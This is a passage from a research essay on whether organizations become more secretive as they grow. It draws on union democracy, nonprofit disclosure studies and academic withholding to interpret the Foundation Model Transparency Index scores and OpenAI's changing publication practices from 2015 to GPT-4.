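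### The printers who kept two parties

The best-known exception to Michels's law is the International Typographical Union, which represented North American printers who set type for newspapers and books. Two permanent parties competed for its offices, and each accepted the other as legitimate. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the union in their 1956 book *Union Democracy*. Lipset (1988) recalled that he first wrote about it as a student in 1943 because it was both large and democratic, which Michels had thought impossible.

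In the early 1950s Lipset and Trow surveyed ordinary members, the chairmen of print shops and the leaders of both parties in New York. They sampled shops first, then people within them, so they could compare men with similar backgrounds who worked in very different places, such as large and small shops. Coleman joined them after the survey data came in. They surveyed only 434 ordinary members, but the differences between settings were large and consistent.

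*Union Democracy* gives several explanations for the union's democracy, which AcaWiki's summary sorts into six groups: the history and structure of the union and its industry, the status and culture of printers, what drew members into union activities, fair access to political resources, the union's laws and values, and the lasting divisions that kept both parties alive. The book mostly compares two variables at a time, so it can't show how much each of these contributed.

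George Strauss (1991), who reviewed several decades of research on unions in a chapter also called *Union Democracy*, thought the printers' social ties were especially important. He uses the term "occupational community" for workers who are proud of their trade, talk to each other on the job and socialize after work. Such a community produces activists who can check the leaders, organize an opposition and pass on information. He also cites Lipset's later argument that union officers have less reason to cling to their posts when ordinary members earn nearly as much as they do, because they lose little money if they lose an election.

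Like the printers, AI researchers have a strong occupational community and often know people at rival labs, which should make it harder for executives to control what staff know. But researchers, unlike the printers, can't vote their leaders out, and an executive who owns shares in the company may lose a great deal by leaving.

Party competition also affected what the union let people read. Strauss notes that union newspapers typically refuse to print dissenting views. Among the printers, the opposition made this a political issue. According to Brewster's *Parties in the Printing Trades* (1922), the Progressive party was united by dislike of the ruling machine, a wish for cheaper administration, and a demand for more room in the official journal for dissenting opinions. So even in this union the leadership evidently restricted the journal, but it faced organized opponents who could campaign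 against the restriction and hoped to win office. Few organizations have opponents like this, and critics of an AI lab's secrecy can't take over its management.

The printers' union is enough to disprove a law that allows no exceptions, but it is weak evidence of what usually happens, since Lipset chose it because it was unusual. Strauss knew of only one other true party system in the literature, in the 13,000-member Port Kembla branch of an Australian ironworkers' union.

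The wider research on unions is inconclusive about the effect of size. Support for the printers' national opposition was strongest in the large local branches, because small branches depended too much on the national leadership to act independently. J. David Edelstein and Malcolm Warner compared British and American unions in the 1970s and, according to Strauss's summary, found no consistent relationship between a national union's size and how democratic it was. Large unions have more remote leaders, but they also have big branches and regional bodies that can challenge headquarters.

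Computers eventually destroyed the printers' craft. Membership peaked at around 120,000 in the late 1960s and had fallen to about 45,000 by 1986, according to the American Postal Workers Union's history *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003). In November 1986 the members voted by more than four to one to join the Communications Workers of America, according to the Los Angeles Times column *The Nation* (1986). Democracy in the union had already weakened by then. Strauss blames a split between the high-status typographers, whose jobs were disappearing, and the mailers, who had lower status but more secure jobs. He also cites research in which Kay Stratton partly blames the merging of many small branches. The merged branches were larger, which gives the growth explanation some support. But the union as a whole was shrinking fast, so its own growth can't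 have caused the decline in democracy.

### Larger charities usually disclose more

Accounting researchers have measured transparency directly, usually by checking whether an organization publishes its accounts or completes a voluntary profile. Their work tests the growth explanation well because a charity's accounts contain little that a rival could copy. If large charities hid their accounts more often than small ones, competition would probably not be the reason.

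Most of the evidence suggests that larger organizations disclose more, not less. GuideStar, an online database of US nonprofits, awards seals to organizations that add information about themselves. Candid's *A look at organizations that have earned GuideStar Seals of Transparency* reports that about 5% of US nonprofits had a seal. A quarter of the seal holders had annual revenue above $1 million, compared with 6% of all nonprofits. These figures imply that about 21% of nonprofits above $1 million had a seal, against about 4% of smaller ones. *An Investigation on Practical Information Disclosures by Non-Profit Organizations in China* cites studies that linked disclosure to size in China and to both size and age in Belgium.

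Companies show the same pattern. In a 1999 meta-analysis of 29 studies, Kamran Ahmed and John Courtis found that larger companies disclosed more in their annual reports.

This is strong evidence against any simple rule that growth makes organizations secretive. It concerns finances and governance, where the theories of Michels and Weber suggest large organizations would be most guarded. The pattern has ordinary explanations. A large charity already employs accountants, so publishing a report costs it relatively little, and more people ask it questions.

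Hospitals in Taiwan are an exception. In 2003 the country's health department began asking nonprofit medical institutions to publish their financial statements on its website, but did not require it. Saxton, Kuo and Ho (2011) found in *The Determinants of Voluntary Financial Disclosure by Nonprofit Organizations* that 15 of the 40 institutions had agreed. They estimated the probability of disclosure from seven characteristics, including revenue, debt and the make-up of the board. With the other six at their averages, an institution with 2.7 times the revenue of another was about 33 percentage points less likely to disclose.

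Saxton and his colleagues had predicted this. They argued that the largest hospitals attract the most attention from politicians and the public, and therefore have the most to lose from disclosure. They admit that researchers more often use the same argument to predict that large organizations will disclose more, to satisfy their critics. A theory that can explain either result doesn't help much in forecasting what an AI lab will do. With seven characteristics and only 40 institutions, the figure of 33 points could easily be far off, although the direction stayed the same under other measures of size.

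Two of their other findings are relevant to AI organizations. Hospitals with more long-term debt disclosed less, perhaps because banks inspect a borrower's books in private, so the hospital has less need to satisfy the public. An AI company with a few large investors can also give them information privately, as can a safety nonprofit with one main funder. Hospitals with a higher proportion of outsiders on their boards also disclosed less. Saxton and his colleagues suggest that independent directors can supervise managers themselves and so feel less need for the public's help. If that is right, adding independent directors to a lab's board might improve supervision without increasing public disclosure.

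### Donors reward openness

The Taiwanese hospitals got only about 4% of their revenue from donations, which may explain why they differ from other nonprofits. Harris and Neely (2021) studied more than 14,000 US nonprofits in *Determinants and Consequences of Nonprofit Transparency* and found that those relying more on contributions were more transparent. Nonprofits were also more transparent if they had stronger governance, better performance or more professional staff, or were in states that require charities to make their audited accounts public. The result for professional staff is some evidence against Weber's expectation that trained officials would guard information from outsiders. It fits better with the idea that accountants and managers bring professional standards of disclosure with them.

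Nonprofits seem to gain from being open. *Accountants Prove Transparency Boosts Giving*, in The NonProfit Times, reports Harris and Neely's estimate that more transparent organizations received 53% more in contributions the following year. Candid, which awards transparency seals to nonprofits and has an interest in their success, analysed 148,786 charities and found that seal holders received 62% more than others after controlling for size, age and governance. *Do Nonprofit Ratings Help Donors Make Better Decisions?* (Haque, 2026) found smaller effects in records from 2014 to 2018. Any seal raised donations by about 7%, and platinum, the highest grade, was associated with 34% more than no seal.

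These estimates make the link between size and openness harder to interpret. If disclosure attracts money, some charities are large because they were open, and comparing large and small charities in the same year can't separate this from an effect of growth on openness. To find out whether growth changes how open a charity is, researchers would have to follow charities that grew for an unrelated reason, such as an unexpected bequest, and see whether they published more or less afterwards.

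Haque also found that donors didn't penalize badly performing charities that held a seal. Charities earn a seal by filling in a profile, which may leave out whatever is most embarrassing. Larger charities could therefore score well on all these measures while hiding more of what an investigator would want to see.

Smaller studies suggest that outside demands matter as well. In *An empirical study on the determinants of information disclosure*, which covered 101 Malaysian nonprofits, those with external auditors, government grants and healthier finances disclosed more. Irish nonprofits can choose whether to follow a reporting standard that is compulsory for charities in the UK. In *Voluntary Adoption of Recommended Reporting Practices*, data on 6,593 Irish nonprofits over several years show that adoption rose steadily. DiMaggio and Powell would expect this where a neighbouring country treats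 a form of disclosure as normal, and it means that a field of organizations doesn't necessarily become more secretive as it ages.

How much of this applies to AI depends on who provides the money. A charity that asks thousands of strangers for donations needs to look trustworthy to people who will never visit it, but a lab that sells subscriptions doesn't have to publish its research to please customers, because they can judge the product by using it. Charities' willingness to disclose their accounts is also a poor guide to whether labs will disclose their methods. Companies that rely on trade secrets are a closer match. Glaeser found that they disclosed more harmless information while becoming less transparent overall. The charity studies make it plausible that a growing lab would publish more about its finances and governance if the people it depends on asked for that in public.

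### Scientists who compete

University scientists can help test the competition explanation because they can work in similar institutions but differ greatly in how much they stand to gain from a discovery. *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (Blumenthal et al., 1997) reports a survey that received 2,167 replies from faculty at the 50 US universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. About 20% of respondents had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, for reasons that included applying for a patent, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of results they didn't like. About 9% had refused to share results with other university scientists.

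Scientists who were commercializing their research had about three times the odds of having delayed publication as those who were not, after controlling for other characteristics. If 15% of scientists without commercial projects had delayed, for example, about 36% of otherwise similar scientists with them would have. Having a research relationship with a company raised the odds by only about a third.

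The size of the employer can't easily explain this difference, since all the scientists worked at large research universities. The survey doesn't prove that commercial work makes people secretive, because scientists with patentable results have more reason both to start a commercial project and to delay a paper. In many countries, inventors who publish too early can lose patent rights. But protecting those rights is still a commercial reason for delay, unrelated to layers of management.

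For AI labs, delays may matter less than whether the work is eventually published. A scientist who waits for a patent can usually publish once the application is filed, and a six-month wait, like the one Google DeepMind reportedly introduced for some papers, would not count as drift if everything eventually appeared. But a company that protects its training methods as trade secrets never reaches a point where publishing them is safe. Academic surveys therefore probably understate how far competition can reduce publication in a company.

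Competition can also make people secretive when no money is involved. John Walsh and Wei Hong compared surveys of scientists from 1966 and 1998 and found that fewer in the later survey felt safe discussing their current work with others. In their 2003 letter to *Nature*, *Secrecy Is Increasing in Step with Competition*, they attributed the change to scientists' worry that someone else would publish first. Two surveys 32 years apart can't rule out other causes. Science also grew enormously between them, which may well have contributed by putting more people to work on the same problems. A growing field can therefore become more secretive even if no laboratory in it gets larger. This is a real possibility in AI, where dozens of companies now train similar models.

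People sometimes withhold material because sharing it takes too much work, rather than for strategic reasons. *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (Campbell et al., 2002) found that 47% of geneticists who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind a published paper had been refused at least once in three years. Among those who admitted refusing a request, 80% said that providing the material took too much effort, 64% wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's ability to publish, and 53% wanted to protect their own. An AI lab with huge internal code bases and data sets could easily have the same problem. Growth may then reduce sharing simply by making the material harder to prepare, and a lab could fix much of this by paying someone to prepare it.

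### When companies stop doing science

*The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, 2018) tracks large companies between 1980 and 2006 and shows that their scientists published less over time across a range of industries. Investors also placed less value on the companies' scientific research, while the value they placed on patents held steady. Companies still wanted inventions based on science, but they were less willing to do the research themselves.

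Companies published fewer papers mostly because they did less research, rather than because they became more secretive. The three economists concluded that changes in publication practices did not explain the fall. It coincided with globalization and with companies concentrating on a narrower range of businesses. A company with fewer product lines has fewer places to use an unexpected discovery, so basic research pays less.

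This supports the competition explanation only indirectly, because foreign rivals can make research less profitable without making anyone hide results. However, Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer later found that firms cut back on research when rivals used it. The growth explanation has even less support, since the companies that published less were also becoming more specialized.

An AI lab that publishes fewer papers has therefore not necessarily become secretive, because it might have moved staff from research to products, as many older companies did. But leading AI labs have been increasing their research while publishing less about their best models. A lab that spends more on research each year and publishes fewer papers is probably withholding results, and the history of corporate science offers no innocent explanation for doing both.

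## Scoring AI companies over several years

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to tracking the same AI companies over time. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large AI models trained on broad collections of data and used for many tasks. A team led from Stanford University has published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in the first edition to 58 in the second, then fell to about 41 in the third.

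These averages rose briefly and then lost most of the gain, but about two-thirds of the latest fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The remaining third is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, uses the averages to conclude that AI companies "grew less transparent".

### How the scoring works

Each edition scores a company on its flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and safeguards. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles incidents. For example, a company earns one point for disclosing its five largest sources of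 licensed training data and another for disclosing statistics on how often it acts against users who break its rules. Disclosing an organization chart counts as much as disclosing the results of risk tests.

The researchers gathered their evidence differently each year. In 2023 they searched for information that 10 companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to write reports answering all 100 questions, and scored the 14 that agreed. In 2025 they asked 23, and only seven agreed. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the Index, reports in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that the share of companies willing to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers wrote reports on six other important companies themselves, using an AI agent to look for documents they had missed.

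Two researchers score every indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. The company then sees its draft scores and can dispute them or publish new information. In 2025 this stage raised the average score by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, gained 19. A company that assigns staff to respond will therefore do better than an equally open one that does not respond. Companies can also earn some points without revealing the information, for instance by explaining that only their cloud supplier knows how much energy the training used.

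### Where the fall in 2025 comes from

The rise in 2024 came largely from the new way of gathering evidence. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 while OpenAI's rose from 48 to 49, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). Both companies were scored on the same models as six months earlier, so neither change reflects a new product. AI21 had answered the questions and, in the process, published its model's first model card. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) calculates that newly disclosed information added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44, only 7 points higher than in 2023.

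Anyone can now read these disclosures, so they count as transparency. But the 2023 scores measured what companies had published unprompted, while the 2024 scores also measured what they would say when a university asked. Several companies also gained easy points on labour practices by stating that they used no outside workers to produce training data.

The 2025 edition changed most of the indicators and scored a different set of companies. Nine companies appear in both editions, so comparing only those nine removes the effect of changing the set. The table also gives their 2023 scores where they exist.

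| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| *Average of the nine* | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

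Before rounding, the headline average fell by 17.2 points, from 57.9 for 14 companies in 2024 to 40.7 for 13 companies in 2025. The average for the nine companies in the table, which were scored in both years, fell by 6.1 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. That is about 35% of the headline fall.

The other 65% of the fall comes from changes in which developers were scored. The five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged 62.6, including BigCode, an open research project that had the top score of 85. Losing them accounts for 2.6 points of the fall, and adding four newcomers accounts for 8.5. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Nobody had scored these four before, so their low scores can't show that they became more secretive.

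Even the remaining 6 points may exaggerate the change in companies' behaviour. Anthropic and the French company Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports scored much higher in 2025, averaging 54, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers wrote. Among the seven companies that wrote their own in both years, the average fell only from 56.0 to 54.1. However, large gains by IBM and by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, held that average up. Five of the seven scored lower, and the median change was a loss of 6 points.

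The indicators also became stricter. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are altered versions of old ones and 9 are unchanged. For example, a company could get a point in 2024 for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that published the same kinds of information in both years could therefore lose points, and the stricter indicators alone might explain a fall of 6 points.

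Tougher marking can't easily explain why companies moved so far apart. IBM and Meta were 4 points apart in 2024 and 64 apart in 2025, although in each year both companies faced the same questions and wrote their own reports. Effort probably explains part of the gap, since IBM's answers closely follow the sample answers the researchers supplied. But Wan and colleagues found that several companies had stopped disclosing particular facts, a change that doesn't depend on how well they filled in the form.

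Six of the companies have scores for all three editions. Their average rose from 35.8 in 2023 to 53.8 in 2024, then fell to 43.0 in 2025. Only Meta and OpenAI finished below their 2023 scores. They went from the top two of the six in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, which makes them the best candidates for a drift toward secrecy. Anthropic's score rose by 10 points over the same two years, even though the company was growing very fast and didn't write its own 2025 report. OpenAI was also growing quickly, but its score fell by 13 points, so growth alone doesn't predict whether a company's score will rise or fall.

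The Index's average also doesn't reflect the information lost when companies drop out. Microsoft scored 62 in 2024 and declined to take part in 2025. Stability AI, which had scored 58, did not reply to the researchers. One company that declined said its team was too busy to write a report, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. A company may refuse because it is less willing to disclose or just because it has less time for questionnaires, but outsiders get less information either way.

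### What companies stopped disclosing

The clearest evidence of drift in the Index comes from companies that disclosed a fact about one model and withheld it for the next. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the computing power, energy and emissions involved in training, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, then stopped naming a supplier. Meta gave the number and type of chips it used to train Llama 2, including the figure of 16,000 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and the total hours.

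Some companies also published less about their safeguards over time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how human reviewers and automated systems detect misuse, and said that offenders could receive warnings, suspensions or bans. Its card for the later o3 model says little more on this subject than that the model can refuse some requests for images. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 described the kinds of behaviour the company tried to prevent, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't give a total, so the cases show that companies stopped publishing some kinds of information but not how common this was.

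The subjects companies are most secretive about help distinguish between the possible causes. The table shows the percentage of points that four companies earned on selected subjects in 2025, along with the average for all 13 companies.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | IBM | xAI | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 31 |
| Size and make-up of the data | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 15 |
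| Computing power | 0 | 0 | 100 | 11 | 26 |
| Risks | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 32 |
| Safeguards in the model | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 37 |
| Rules for users | 100 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 69 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose far more than average about risks and safeguards, but almost nothing about data and computing power. If growth made companies secretive in general, they should be vague about everything. The pattern fits competition better, because rivals could use the details of how a company trained its model. It also fits fear of lawsuits, at least for data. The risk scores need some caution, because a company gets a point for publishing the results of its risk tests, but only IBM released enough material for outsiders to repeat them.

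The companies' own explanations also mostly point to competition. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's entry says the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google withheld its computing figures partly because rivals might use them to work out its approach, and added that the figures could help "bad actors" reconstruct its methods. Safety is the more flattering reason, so Anthropic's admission that it is protecting a commercial advantage is more believable than a safety explanation would have been.

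In the 2024 edition, average scores improved in every area except access to training data, where they fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attributed the fall to the risk of liability if the data turned out to contain copyrighted, private or illegal material. This is an unusually clear sign of legal caution, because neither the size of the companies nor the new reporting method can explain why only this score fell. However, the set of companies had also changed, so some of the fall may reflect different companies rather than new caution at the old ones.

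### Size, age and customers

The 2025 scores don't show a clear effect of a company's size or age on its transparency. IBM, which is more than a century old and has hundreds of thousands of employees, scored 95, the highest score in the history of the Index. xAI, founded in 2023, scored 14. Counting xAI as a start-up, the five established technology companies averaged 46 and the eight start-ups averaged 37. Without IBM, the established companies averaged 34, slightly less than the start-ups.

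This counts against the idea that large, old organizations are always secretive, but it doesn't directly test whether a lab becomes more secretive as it grows, because IBM was already enormous before foundation models existed. IBM also has less to protect. It estimated that its flagship model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 million to $8 million, while the leading labs spend many times as much. Wan and colleagues observed that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it. A company's secrecy may therefore depend on how valuable its methods are to a rival, regardless of how many people it employs.

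The type of customer a company serves seems to matter more than its size. The researchers sorted companies by whether they offered a consumer app, direct access for software developers, or both. The four that offered only developer access, which the researchers treat as selling mainly to businesses, scored 68 on average. The seven that offered both averaged 30, and the two that offered only an app, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5.

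This gap is recent. In 2024, the four business-focused companies averaged 59, compared with 52 for the five others that appear in both editions. In 2025, the business-focused average rose to 68 and the others' fell to 34, so the gap grew from 7 points to 34. The two groups also differ in other ways, and four companies is a very small sample. Amazon, one of the four business-focused companies, scored only 39.

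A plausible reason for the pattern is that a bank building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know where the data came from and how well the safeguards work, while someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday has little use for that information. In 2024 some developers told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. This resembles the finding that charities relying more on donations tend to disclose more.

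But business customers can also get answers privately, as the banks that lent to Taiwanese hospitals presumably did. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies selling to businesses prioritize informing those clients directly. One company refused to take part in 2025 because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies focused on business customers. Companies that hold this view are less likely to write a report, so the Index may overstate how open business-focused developers are as a group.

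### Have the largest companies become alike?

The largest developers appear to fit DiMaggio and Powell's prediction that organizations in the same field become alike. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Their scores ranged from 12 to 54 in 2023, but only from 31 to 46 in 2025.

Most of that narrowing comes from Amazon's rise from 12 to 39. Among the other four, the range shrank only from 18 points to 15. Across the nine companies in both recent editions, the range grew from 34 points to 77. New companies also don't seem to start near a common norm, since xAI began 17 points below the Forum's lowest-scoring member.

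Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but neither company earned a point on 52 of those 85. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest instead that the big companies want to avoid very low rankings but gain little from high ones. This would produce similar scores even if no company imitated another.

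### Comparing each model with the one before

Changes to the Index's indicators matter less if researchers score old and new models on the same ones. Islam and Zaman (2026) did this in *What Carries Forward?*, using 24 indicators from the 2025 edition that concern pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of training. They scored 41 model entries from 17 families, which are series of models such as Meta's Llama. They used ChatGPT to collect the evidence and propose scores, which both researchers then checked against the documents.

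Ten of the families had more than one entry, giving 24 comparisons between consecutive releases. The score fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Later models lost credit for an indicator 38 times and gained it 28 times.

Falls outnumbered rises 11 to 6, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size. If each of the 17 changes were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the probability of 11 or more falls would be about 0.17. The probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 0.33. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they treat a pattern as more than luck.

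The comparisons aren't independent either. DeepSeek contributes five of them, and its reporting habits probably carry over from one model to the next. A stricter test counts each family once by comparing its first and last entries. Six families ended lower than they started, two ended higher and two ended level. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of six or more falls among eight changes would be about 0.14. The audit leans towards a decline but can't establish one, and both tests are weak. Even if two-thirds of all changes were falls, a sample of 17 would usually fail to show it at the 0.05 level.

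Some features of the method could also make a decline look larger than it was. The researchers scored the documentation available in 2026, not on release day, so older models had had longer to accumulate it. They gave a new model credit for an older report only if the developer said the report still applied. A developer whose practices hadn't changed would therefore lose points if it didn't say so.

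The scores of individual model families are more informative than the total. DeepSeek scored 6 out of 24 for its first three entries, then 5, 4 and 3, while continuing to release its weights. This is the steadiest decline in the sample, and anyone who checked only whether the models could be downloaded would have missed it. Microsoft's Phi rose from 5 to 9 before falling to 7 and then 3. Alibaba's Qwen fell from 5 to 3 and then returned to 5.

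The first version of Llama scored 10, Llama 2 scored 6 and Llama 3.1 scored 8. For the first version, Meta named its data sources, gave the proportion taken from each, and explained how it cleaned and filtered the data. The Llama 2 report didn't name the sources, and it didn't explain the processing well enough to earn points. The Llama 3.1 report explained the processing again but still didn't name the sources. A company that feared lawsuits would have a reason to describe its processing but not its sources. A general tendency to disclose less as the company grew would not explain why Meta resumed disclosing one but not the other.

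An unchanged total can also hide losses on individual indicators. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from a nonprofit that publishes its data and code, both scored 17. But OLMo 3 gained credit for three indicators and lost credit for three others, including the amount of computing power used in the final training run.

All 41 entries are models whose weights are available to download, so the audit doesn't cover Claude, Gemini or the closed versions of GPT, which are the subject of most complaints about secrecy. The entries are also not a random sample of open models, because the researchers normally required a technical report. A developer that stopped writing reports would usually drop out of the series instead of receiving a lower score.

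### What happened before 2023

The Index began too late to capture some of the most important changes. When the first edition appeared, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, said that companies in the field were already becoming less transparent (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023). The 2023 scores are therefore a poor baseline for a company like OpenAI, which had published far more about its earlier models than about GPT-4.

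Zhihan Xu and Eni Mustafaraj looked further back in a 2024 study of the documents that OpenAI published with its successive GPT models. As Islam and Zaman summarize it, OpenAI became clearer about the models' limitations and uses but more opaque about how it had developed them. The imaginary lab Heron changed in the same way. OpenAI's 2025 scores fit this pattern too, as it earned 60% of the points for risks and none for computing power.

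Counts of research papers would be another way to look back before 2023, and they would measure how much research a company publishes, which none of the Index's 100 indicators does. But the available counts don't follow individual labs from year to year. Coakley and colleagues counted papers for the field as a whole, and the figures reported from Ioannidis's study are totals for each company. Stanford HAI's figure, that companies released over 90% of their notable models without the training code, covers only 2025.

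## OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's documents cover the years that the Transparency Index missed. The company announced most of its decisions in writing and usually gave a reason, and lawsuits and leaks later revealed emails and contracts that it had kept private. With these records, we can compare each change with OpenAI's stated reason and with what was happening to its money, staff and rivals at the time, though one company's history can't show how common a drift to secrecy is.

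### From the launch to the Charter

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on December 11, 2015 as a nonprofit research company. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. This was a fairly soft promise, because OpenAI didn't commit to publishing everything and didn't mention training data or model weights.

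Backers had committed $1 billion to OpenAI, which said that freedom from financial obligations would let it focus on benefiting people. Fortune (2015) contrasted this with corporate research, which companies often published but which ultimately served commercial interests. In 2016 OpenAI told the US tax authorities that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products, according to AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

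On January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI launched, its co-chair Elon Musk forwarded his colleagues an email warning him that open-sourcing AI might be very dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that the danger depended on a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves extremely fast. If safe AI was also harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. So as OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

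OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued the company. In the main text of its post, OpenAI cut off Sutskever's sentence after the word "science". In the full email, Sutskever goes on to say that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes".

Donations fell far short of the billion dollars. OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. In early 2017 its leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. That July, Sutskever sent an email proposing that the lab grow from 600 to 5,000 specialized processors and from 55 to 200 staff by January 2020. OpenAI (2024) released the email in a second post about Musk. Musk and the other founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about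 who should control it, and Musk left in February 2018.

The public heard only part of this. Fortune (2019) reported OpenAI's explanation that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave Musk a conflict of interest. Musk was indeed planning to build a competitor inside Tesla, but OpenAI did not publish its account of the fight over majority ownership until 2024, when it needed that account for its legal defence. OpenAI was therefore already withholding information about its governance when it had well under 200 staff.

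OpenAI published a Charter of principles in spring 2018, shortly before presenting it to Congress that April (OpenAI, 2018). OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter doesn't give competition or revenue as a reason to publish less, although OpenAI said elsewhere in the document that it had to be at the cutting edge and expected to need substantial resources.

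### GPT-2, withheld and then released

OpenAI first acted on this forecast ten months later, in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI cited the Charter's forecast and called its decision an experiment.

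*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academics who study language processing as largely negative. Their complaints included that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% the size of the full model and the next was about a quarter. In August, OpenAI released a version about half the size of the full model and said that evidence of misuse could still change its plan to publish the full model. Selected research partners got early access to the larger models. In November, nine months after the announcement, OpenAI published the full model with its code and weights. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, although one partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to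 write propaganda.

This episode fits the danger explanation well. OpenAI said what it was withholding and why, showed the withheld model to outsiders, set a date for reviewing the decision, and eventually released everything it had said was too risky except the full dataset. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect but recalled that the company had really been nervous.

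Money explains the outcome much less well. In March 2019, a month after withholding GPT-2, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company that could pay investors a limited return, saying it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. If investors had wanted GPT-2 kept private, OpenAI probably wouldn't have published it four months later. But other groups had released larger models by then, so OpenAI gave up little by releasing GPT-2.

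### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, which it introduced in 2020. Customers could use the model only through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's answer. OpenAI said it chose this approach because selling access would help pay for its research, most organizations would struggle to run such a large model themselves, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse.

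The argument about misuse is serious. OpenAI later repeated to a US government agency that a company can cut off an abusive customer but can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. However, this was also true of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released after a trial period. The API was also OpenAI's first product, and this time the company listed revenue first among its reasons. In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology.

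OpenAI still published a long paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size and design and outlined its training data. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such large models. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

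| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Released after nine months | Withheld | Withheld |
| Size | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Training data | Method of collection described, full set withheld | Sources partly named | Withheld |
| Training method | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Reasons given for withholding | Misuse | Revenue, difficulty of running the model, misuse | Competition, safety |

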